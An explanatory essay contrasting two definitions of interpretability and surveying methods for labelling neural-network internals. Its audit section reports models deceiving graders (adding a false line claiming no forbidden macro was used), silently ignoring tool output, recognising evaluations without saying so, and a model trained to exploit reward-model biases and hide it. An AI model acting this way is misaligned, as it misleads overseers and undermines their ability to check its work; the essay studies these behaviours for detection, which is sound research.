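# Two Definitions of an Interpretable Model: Meaningful Internal Parts and Reasoning Without Black-Box Experiments

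## Where the two definitions come from

Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how an AI model reaches its outputs. Stanford HAI's *What is Interpretability?* defines it in roughly these terms and contrasts an interpretable model with a "black box", whose workings are opaque even to experts. This definition leaves open what someone would have to know, or be able to do, to count as understanding a model.

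Under one definition, a model is interpretable if people know what its internal parts mean, so that they can point to one quantity and say it stands for rain, and to another and say it stands for a tree. Under the other, a model is interpretable if people can work things out about it, such as how it will behave on an input nobody has tried, without running it. A small example about a garden sprinkler shows that the two definitions are not equivalent.

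### Models, nodes and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the word "tree" or a patient's records into a probability of death. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, contains many adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples, and after that the weights stay fixed. The activations, which are the values the network computes on its way to the output, change from one input to the next. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights of 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give an activation of 5, and the inputs 1 and 3 give an activation of 0.

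An internal node is any quantity that a model computes between input and output. Examples include a single neuron's activation, a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' activations), and a variable in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a graph of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on its parents, the variables with arrows pointing into it.

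A black-box experiment feeds a model chosen inputs and records only the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, uses symbols to contrast behavioural and mechanistic study, with f for the model and θ for its parameters. Behavioural study collects pairs of an input x and its output f(x), for inputs drawn from a finite test set. Mechanistic study examines θ and the activations that θ produces. Researchers can also intervene by changing an internal value while the model runs and observing the effect. An intervention is an experiment, but not a black-box one, because it requires access to the model's internals.

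The word "finite" matters because black-box experiments could in principle reveal everything about a model's behaviour. As the forum post *Learning human preferences* points out, someone with complete black-box access could compute every input-output pair by running the model. In practice there are too many inputs to try. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2 to the power 784 possibilities, a number with 237 digits, so any test set covers a vanishingly small share of them. A 2022 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the internals of neural networks, compares understanding a network to reading a program's code. Code is a finite description of what a program does, so a programmer can read it instead of treating the program as a function over a huge space of inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description, "if we can somehow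 understand them".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the practical worry behind this with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give out information its developers meant it to withhold. The only way to find one is by trial and error. Amodei argues that if developers could look inside the model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

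### The sprinkler network

In 2022 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), published *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* on the discussion forum LessWrong. The two definitions come from his argument against the common view that models built from logic, probability or causal graphs are easy to interpret while neural networks are not.

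Wentworth starts with a Bayes net in the style of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist best known for the mathematics of causation. It has five variables. The season affects how likely it is that the sprinkler runs and how likely it is that rain falls. Either of those can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor for each variable:

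P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

Such a model is attractive because its reasoning matches common sense. Suppose that on a spring day rain falls with probability 0.4 and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.1, independently. Suppose also that the sidewalk gets wet with probability 0.9 if exactly one of the two happens, 0.99 if both do, and never if neither does. Then the chance of a wet sidewalk is about 42%. Somebody who sees that it is wet should raise their probability of rain from 40% to 87%. If they then learn that the sprinkler was running, the probability of rain drops to 42%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. People would reason in much this way about an actual sidewalk, so the model looks very clear.

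Wentworth then notes how much of that clarity comes from the words. Nothing in the product above depends on the word "rain". Renaming the five variables X1 to X5 changes none of the numbers. Observing X4 still raises the probability of X3 from 40% to 87%, and observing X2 as well still brings it back to 42%. A program that used the network would behave identically, and the same code could even model something else. In Wentworth's example, the season affects room temperature and exercise, those two affect how well a person sleeps, and sleep affects the next day's productivity. Only the names differ; the arrows are the same. Replacing the names with random strings leaves the model's content unchanged, but "now it looks a lot less interpretable".

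Wentworth accepts that this is unfair to the Bayes net, which does useful calculations with probabilities and was never supposed to connect words to sidewalks, but replies that connecting a model's internal symbols and quantities to things outside the model is "exactly what interpretability is all about". Wentworth compares this with finding a neuron in a neural network that activates reliably in response to trees, and only to trees. Researchers would count that as a success because they would know what the neuron corresponds to in the world. The equivalent task for a Bayes net would be to remove all the labels, since naming a variable "tree" is no evidence that it tracks trees, and then try to work out again what each variable stands for.

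The first half of this argument is hard to fault. The arithmetic doesn't use names, so a name alone cannot show that a node tracks anything. The second half is a claim about what "interpretability" ought to cover, and the renaming exercise does not establish it. With the labels removed, someone can still work out with pencil and paper that, once X4 is known, evidence for X2 will lower the probability of X3 and X1 will add nothing about X5. They can still reason about what the model will do, even though they can no longer say what its variables represent.

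One commenter on the post imagined a deep network in which an unlabelled node happens to track the season. Its user could still predict whether the sidewalk was wet, but could not explain that it is wet because it rained, and that it rained because it is spring. The user could say only that the sidewalk is wet because one numbered node is near 1 and another is near 0.7, and an outsider would have no way to check that argument. Another commenter pointed out that some understanding does not require knowing what the parts mean. An engineer might recognise that one portion of a model carries out a Fourier transform, the standard procedure for splitting a signal into frequencies, and replace it with a library routine without knowing what the signal represents.

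A third commenter denied that replacing the labels with random strings leaves the content unchanged. This person argued that variables have labels because the data do, and that a model with its labels describes a known process in the world, while the same model without them describes an unknown one. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as part of the model. Wentworth is right if "the model" means only the calculation, but if it also includes the key that matches columns of data to variables, then removing the key removes part of the model. Even so, the key helps only with variables that somebody measured, because a variable created by the learning procedure has no matching column in the data.

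### Two wordings

The two definitions appear together in one comment on the post. The commenter suggested that by interpretability Wentworth meant that "we can attach values meaningful to people to internal nodes of the model". "Values" here has to mean something like "meanings", since the nodes already have numbers. The commenter then restated the argument for a model whose inputs are raw pixels, which individually mean nothing to people, and whose output does mean something, such as whether a picture contains a cat. The question is then whether some part in between matches a human category, such as an ear detector. The commenter agreed that finding such parts seems equally hard for any kind of model of the same complexity, but would not call that difficulty "uninterpretability".

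In a footnote to the comment, the commenter asks whether the definition is standard and says they are not a fan of it. They propose instead that an interpretable model is one that "humans can reason about, other than by running black-box experiments" on it.

We will call these the labelling definition and the reasoning definition. Under the labelling definition, a model is interpretable if people can attach meanings they understand to its internal nodes. Under the reasoning definition, it is interpretable if people can reason about it by means other than black-box experiments. The sprinkler network with its names removed is clearly interpretable under the reasoning definition, but not under the labelling definition, at least until somebody recovers the meanings.

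Both definitions come from a forum comment and are loosely worded. The labelling definition doesn't specify how many nodes need a meaning or whether the meaning has to be correct, so taken literally, it would let anyone label any node "sprinkler". The reasoning definition doesn't specify how much reasoning is enough. It allows black-box experiments but requires that people have some other way to learn about the model. Studying the weights, tracing a calculation by hand, intervening on a node and proving a theorem would all seem to qualify.

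*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports that machine learning still has no universally agreed definition of interpretability. Papers most often cite Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's 2017 definition, "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Somebody could satisfy it by labelling nodes or by reasoning about behaviour. The same paper quotes a 2022 definition by Thampi that leans towards reasoning, in which people should be able to predict a model's outcomes consistently, see how sensitive those outcomes are to the inputs or parameters, and identify the model's errors.

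Some papers adopt both ideas without remarking on the difference. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025) gives the goal of interpretability as describing a system's internal components in a way that humans understand, which is close to the labelling definition. It also describes interpretability as how easily a person can predict a model's output for new inputs from its previous outputs. This resembles the reasoning definition but doesn't quite match it, because a person who predicts this way has only studied the results of black-box experiments.

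### White-boxing and grounding

Another commenter on Wentworth's post thought the two sides of the argument were discussing different facets of interpretability, and named them "white-boxing" and "grounding". White-boxing concerns how a model's internal components work together to produce its output. Grounding concerns whether the labels on those components match the features of the world that people would describe with the same words. The commenter's example was a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by asking a series of questions. A reader can easily follow how such a tree reaches its verdict, but that doesn't ensure that the labels in its boxes are true.

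The pair matches the two definitions only roughly. A label is a meaning that someone assigns to a node. Grounding adds a requirement that the labelling definition lacks, which is that the node must match the thing its label names. A model can therefore have a label on every node and still be badly grounded. Wentworth plainly wants the grounded version, since a neuron counts as a tree detector only if it responds robustly to trees.

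White-boxing is one way to meet the reasoning definition, and perhaps the most natural one, but it can fall short. Another participant in the thread considered a decision tree big enough to imitate GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Such a tree is a white box in the sense that every step is open to view, and people could trace any single decision back through the branches. But they could reason about the tree only a little, because they would struggle to say what it would do in novel circumstances without running it.

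An exchange elsewhere in the thread shows how the two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A commenter described a hand-written tree detector that works by looking for green pixels. Its user can tell in advance that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter, so the commenter called it interpretable, though not robust. Someone replied that it is not interpretable, because the interpretation of it as a tree detector is wrong and people who rely on that interpretation will get bad results. Both knew exactly how the detector worked and when it would fail, but the commenter was applying the reasoning definition and the person replying was applying a grounded form of the labelling definition. Changing the label from "tree" to "green" would have satisfied them both, and the person best placed to make that correction is someone who has already worked out what the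 code does.

*Learning human preferences*, the post that makes the point about complete black-box access, draws a similar division while discussing how to work out what an agent wants. It distinguishes black-box access to an agent, white-box access to its internal structure, and "structured white-box access", in which tags identify the parts of that structure. In this scheme, meanings are a layer on top of the mechanism, and an observer may have access to only some of the tags. People seem to have a mixture of these kinds of access to one another. They observe each other's behaviour and have a rough theory of what goes on inside, so when a speaker freezes on stage, the audience infers fear.

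### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

The contrast between the two definitions is older than the thread. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called models interpretable although the term had no formal technical meaning, and concluded that it covered several distinct ideas. One broad group concerns transparency, or how the model works. Another concerns post-hoc explanations, such as a sentence in plain English or a list of similar cases, which give useful information after the fact but often don't show how the model reached its answer. Lipton divided transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

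A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Simulatability is a property of the whole model, and small models are more likely to have it. Lipton notes that for models such as decision trees it can refer to either the size of the model or the work needed to make a prediction, because the size can grow much faster than the work. A tree with twenty yes-or-no questions in a row can have over a million endpoints, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but each prediction takes only twenty steps. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) later made simulatability, in Lipton's wording, their design goal, with decision trees of only a few nodes as their example. According to a forum post, *how transparency changed over time*, the winning team in a 2018 contest to predict credit risk and explain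 the predictions trained a simple two-layer additive model instead of a black box.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have its own intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model (one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results) might represent how strongly that input is associated with the outcome. Lipton warns that such interpretations can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A likely reason is that people at high risk also tend to get vaccinated, so without the other inputs, the weight on vaccination partly reflects their higher risk. A reader who takes the weight as the effect of the vaccine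 can therefore be wrong even though the input is correctly labeled "vaccinated".

Algorithmic transparency is about the learning procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, even on new data. Deep networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote.

Decomposability is close to the labelling definition but more demanding, since it covers the inputs and parameters as well as the nodes in between. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is therefore not decomposable. Simulatability is the nearest of the three to the reasoning definition, though the fit is looser. A person who steps through a model's arithmetic for one input sees every intermediate value, so this is not a black-box experiment. But if they follow the steps mechanically, they end up with only one output, which they could have got faster by running the model. Reasoning about a model usually means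 reaching a conclusion that covers many inputs, for instance that raising an applicant's income can never lower their credit score. Such a conclusion might follow from a short proof about a model too large for anyone to simulate. Algorithmic transparency also partly resembles the reasoning definition, because a convergence proof is reasoning without trial runs, but the proof establishes a fact about training and may reveal little about what the finished model does.

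Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a specific definition first. The two definitions can still work together, as in a case Lipton takes from a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was accurate in the hospital data because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have received less care. If the model were simple enough to read, someone could foresee this without running it on any patients, but they would have to see that the input lowers the predicted risk and know that the input means asthma. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) builds this dependence on meaning into its account. It defines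 interpretability as a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and the user does the approximating partly by giving meanings to the model's components.

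## How a meaning is attached to an internal node

To keep labels from being arbitrary, researchers treat each label as a prediction about when a node will be active and score its accuracy.

### From a node to a scored label

Researchers first choose a unit, which can be a single neuron, a direction in activation space, or a learned feature (a pattern of activations that a second network has picked out). They then run the model over a large collection of text and save the passages on which the unit takes its highest values. The unit has a separate value at each token, which is a word or piece of a word, so researchers can see exactly where in each passage it was active. A person or, more commonly today, another language model reads the passages and proposes a label for the unit, such as "trees". Finally, a person or model that sees only the label predicts the unit's values on new passages,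 and researchers compare the predictions with the actual values.

Suppose the fresh material consists of five words: "oak", "pine", "branch" (from a sentence about a bank's branch manager), "the" and "ran". A scorer using the label "trees" predicts values of 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0. If the neuron's actual values are 8, 6, 0, 0 and 0, the correlation between the predicted and actual values is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. If the neuron also reaches 6 on "branch", the correlation falls to 0.73. The label still describes the neuron's strongest responses but misses its response to "branch".

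In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this routine in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read the top passages for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and wrote an explanation. It then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score was essentially the correlation in the example above. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more. Most explanations scored poorly. A poor score is hard to interpret because GPT-4 might have written a bad explanation or made bad predictions from a good one, or the neuron might have no short description. At the time, many researchers favoured the last possibility.

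### Why single neurons mix meanings

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing a pattern across several of them.

Suppose a network has two neurons, and a cat produces the activations (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a ship (1, 1). The first neuron is active for cats and ships, and the second for cars and ships, so each of the three patterns has a single meaning but neither neuron does. When a cat and a car appear together, the network cannot distinguish them from a ship, because their patterns add up to the ship's pattern. If such coincidences are rare, they reduce the network's performance only slightly.

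A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the list of activations x from one layer of the model and rewrites it as a weighted sum of directions from a learned list:

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, each fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in this activation, and m is usually much larger than the number of values in x. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following total small, on average over many activations:

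‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second is a penalty on every active feature, weighted by λ, which pushes most features to zero on any one input. In the example, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activation (1, 1) exactly as one unit of "cat" plus one of "car", with a penalty of 2λ. It could also use only the unit-length "ship" direction, (0.71, 0.71), at a strength of 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours "ship", even when the input shows a cat beside a car rather than a ship.

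This objective uses sparsity as a proxy for meaning. The hope is that the few patterns needed to rebuild an activation will be ones that people recognise. The resulting features are only numbered directions, so someone still has to label and score them as they would neurons.

Sparse autoencoders have only partly worked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists features that never activate, features that duplicate one another, and features that change when training restarts from a different random seed. It also lists absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broader one's cases. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "short" because another feature covers that word. The passages that activate it most would still all fit the label "begins with S", so a labeller would not notice the gap. The rebuilt activations were also poor substitutes for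 the real ones, and whatever the autoencoder leaves out gets no label. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder into a language model at a single layer usually cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons and found them easier to label than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of units as a sparse autoencoder's features. This removes one of the main reasons for training the autoencoder.

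The most detailed results come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, which raised its prediction error by 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by function, which they inferred from the neurons that drove it and the neurons that used its output. Most neurons had a single function, or one that far outweighed the rest. AI agents ran their own experiments and wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was deleted, replacing its strong activations with the judge's token-by-token predictions undid 73%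 of the restorable damage. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These numbers are far better than those of 2023, but they measure something easier. Random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to, so "plants", "trees" and "oaks" might all pass the 95% test for the same neuron. The 73% covers only the high activations. Bushnaq's complaint about sparse autoencoders may also apply to the 2.9%, since a small rise in a good model's error can correspond to a large loss of training effort. I would put most weight on the writing test, because a wrong description is unlikely to produce record activations, though the test shows only that the description covers something the neuron responds to strongly.

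Part of the earlier trouble may have come from the usual way of labelling a neuron, which records what activates it and ignores what it then contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is John the Ripper), even though the inputs look unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

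The Jacobian lens is a tool for reading what a neuron contributes. It estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would alter the words the model goes on to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an updated version that discards groups of activations that give noisy estimates. The lens outputs a list of words, so the labels come from the model's own vocabulary and no one has to read the passages that activate the neuron most.

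Nick Cammarata, who worked on the OpenAI study of 2023, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model that supplied much of the early evidence for it. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer made sense when researchers first studied them. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models whose architectures are secret, but expected at least some of them to carry over. Labels are no longer scarce. In November 2026 Neuronpedia (2026), a public library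 of model internals, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

### Names fixed before training

Another way to get labelled nodes is to choose the labels first. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of their network looks at an X-ray of a knee and predicts a list of clinical findings, such as bone spurs. A second part sees only those predictions and grades the arthritis. People have to mark the findings in the training images by hand, and training can then minimise both kinds of error together:

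error in the final answer + λ × (sum of the errors in the named concepts)

The accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks. A doctor who disagreed with the value for bone spurs could also correct it and get a revised grade, which is hard to do with a node whose meaning is unknown. This design seems to satisfy the labelling definition by construction.

A named node can carry more information than its name describes. A node for bone spurs outputs a number such as 0.71 rather than a yes or no, and the difference between 0.71 and 0.74 can encode something else. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) demonstrated this leakage using handwritten digits and a bottleneck with two named nodes, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The second part of the network had to decide whether other digits, such as 7 and 8, were odd or even. The correct answer at both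 nodes is no for all of these digits, so if the nodes carried only their named meanings, the second part would have done no better than chance. It did clearly better because the nodes output slightly different numbers for different digits, and the second part learned to use those differences.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, from the same year, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues traced which parts of an image drove each concept node. The nodes often did not depend on the part of the image that their names referred to.

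Rounding every node to 0 or 1 removes the intermediate values, but it tends to lower accuracy when the list of concepts omits something the task needs, which is also when leakage helps the network most. Leakage matters here because it would not show up in the usual score. The node for bone spurs can predict bone spurs very well while the rest of the network uses it partly for something else. The equivalent in the sprinkler network would be a rain variable whose second decimal place recorded the season. Someone reasoning from the labels would then wrongly predict the effect of changing the rain value.

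### Translating activations into text

These methods all give a node one lasting name. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, instead write a new paragraph for each activation. Each autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

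The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h from one layer of the studied model, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Its prompt is a fixed request to describe a vector, with h itself slotted in where a word would normally go. It writes four or five snippets of text, under 500 tokens in all. The second model, the reconstructor, sees the text and nothing else, and outputs its guess at h. Training makes the average squared error small:

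L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a text that AV writes from h

AV is the verbalizer, which describes the activation h in text, and AR is the reconstructor, which predicts h from that text. If the text leaves out something important about h, the reconstructor can't recover it, and the reconstruction error is large. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and h as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out descriptions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Its reward is the negative of the reconstruction error. Nobody has correct descriptions of activations, and this training doesn't require them.

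Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives a value of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Starting the pair from plain copies did not work, because the verbalizer had not been trained to read an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. So the team first had Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, read snippets of text and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where each snippet stopped. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer's writing from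 drifting too far. The paper acknowledges that the warm start also introduces bias, because the verbalizer is first trained on Opus 4.5's guesses about what the activations mean.

The descriptions became more informative as the error fell. On five tests where the researchers already knew something the activation should contain, scores rose during training for all three Claude models they tried. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test.

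### What the texts revealed in audits

Anthropic used the method while checking Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. In one Russian case, the texts mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue, appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. It seemed to have inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and then found such examples in the data. This case study is the most convincing because the confirmation came from outside the method.

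In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and fell back on that answer. A separate technique that traces influence between features supported this explanation. In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had used a macro after being told not to, and had added a line to its script stating that it had used none. The texts described the line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task, but the model's written output never described it that way.

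The largest set of measurements concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so it matters whether they can recognise one without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the text for any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the share of transcripts flagged or left it unchanged.

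The direction of these changes is more informative than the levels. With 50 texts per transcript, a false alarm in one text per thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts if the alarms were independent. The method can also miss awareness. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the texts showed less awareness than the model's own written reasoning, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant sentences. Even the tokens next to those sentences gave no sign of it. The paper therefore uses the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate what the model believes.

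Anthropic also ran a test with a known answer. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the reward models that grade AI systems during training, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the root cause of this behavior, which was that the target had learned of the biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents that could read the texts and talk to the target found the cause without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased grader.

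However, the conditions somewhat favored the method. The researchers read the layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias, while texts from a later layer named individual biases but never their common cause. They also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals. The texts did not help agents find many more of the individual biases. The texts raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the target's training data, but not of agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training, where a query such as "reward model" turned up the invented study almost immediately.

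The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held traces of the Oxford documents. When a text names the study, the name may come from the activation or from those weights. An auditor looking for the cause of a problem may not care which, but the difference matters when the goal is to label that activation.

### How a fluent text can mislead

The training objective scores a text by the activation that the reconstructor builds from it, so a false text can still score well. Readers naturally take a well-formed sentence about a model's internal state as a report of that state, but the objective does not support that reading.

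The clearest examples are false statements about the input, because anyone can check them. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer produced a false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. The name still conveys the theme of Korean court history, and if that theme accounts for most of the activation, the reconstructor will approximate the activation well despite the false detail. Training on reconstruction error then puts little pressure on the verbalizer to remove it. The measurements fit this account. Deleting true claims from a text hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting on-topic false claims hurt more than deleting unrelated ones, though both patterns were noisy. False claims about the input were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training.

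An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 also leaves 20 to 40% of the variation unexplained, so the text can omit anything in that remainder and still score as well as these systems do.

The two models might also develop a private code, in which odd word choices or the order of the snippets carry information that no human reader would notice. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled the snippets and translated everything into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. Some early runs without the warm start did collapse into garbled text even as their FVE rose, and the researchers expect that enough further training would eventually bring such a code back.

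The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can also reason. Given a hint of Russian in an activation, it could work out what a suspicious model would plausibly be thinking and write that down. The reconstructor began as a copy of the same model and was trained alongside the verbalizer, so the two may well share assumptions. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, which leaves much less room for invention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer "fundamentally a black box", so this method uses one opaque model to label another.

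Their practical advice is to read for themes, to trust claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and to confirm anything important by other means. One such check is to edit a text, rebuild the activation from it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This worked about half the time in an experiment on rhyming. The evidence supports treating the texts as a good source of leads about what an activation contains. That is a weaker claim than "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", the subtitle of Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). All the error rates come from claims about the input. Nobody has a comparable rate for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the claims auditors most want.

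The compute required also limits the method. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Reading one activation requires generating about 500 tokens, so reading the activations at every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

### Concepts, beliefs and goals

A list of active concepts can leave out what an auditor most needs to know. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". To tell which, the auditor needs the proposition, a whole claim that can be true or false, and not just the concepts in it.

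Even when we know which proposition a system represents, we also need to know what attitude the system takes towards it. If a system represents that members of some group are often denied loans, this may be accurate as a belief but would be alarming as a goal. Philosophers call belief, desire and the like propositional attitudes, since each is a stance towards a proposition. People explain one another's actions in these terms, and Chalmers expects that they will need them for AI systems too. The paper's central challenge is "thought logging", building tools that keep a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. Some attitudes are active at a given moment, and in a neural network these would be in the activations. Others are standing attitudes, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and these would be in the weights. A log made only from activations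 would miss standing attitudes until something triggered them.

Chalmers widens the category of beliefs and other attitudes to "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind, to address the objection that AI systems may have no minds and so no beliefs. A thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70 without believing or wanting anything.

The thermostat also shows why attitudes are harder to label than concepts. It holds two numbers, 60 and 70, and "temperature" is a fair label for both. To tell which one is the goal, we have to know that the heater runs whenever the first is below the second. We may not be able to learn this from the inputs that raise or lower each number. So a labelling definition that required attitudes would already include a good part of the reasoning definition. I think Chalmers is right that safety work needs attitudes, but we can't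 identify them by examining one node at a time.

Natural language autoencoders come closer to this than lists of features do, because they output sentences. In the contest over the hidden biases, the sparse autoencoder's output was "chocolate in recipes", while the verbalizer's output was roughly that the model was exploiting a known bias in its grader. But we can trust a sentence about what a model knows only as far as we have evidence that it came from the activation and was not a guess.

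### A change of priorities

For years the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to break a network into interpretable components and describe how they interact to produce behaviour. Success would have met both definitions by giving every part a meaning and explaining the network in a way people could reason from. In December 2026 the team announced that it had moved away from this aim over the past year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to what Smith and seven colleagues called pragmatic interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

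The history of sparse autoencoders suggests why a full account is much harder to obtain than a useful translation into text. A full account needs labels for nearly everything at many layers, and the omissions accumulate from layer to layer. A translation deals with one activation at a time and can be useful even when half its details are wrong, provided an investigator can follow up the lead elsewhere, as with the Russian replies.

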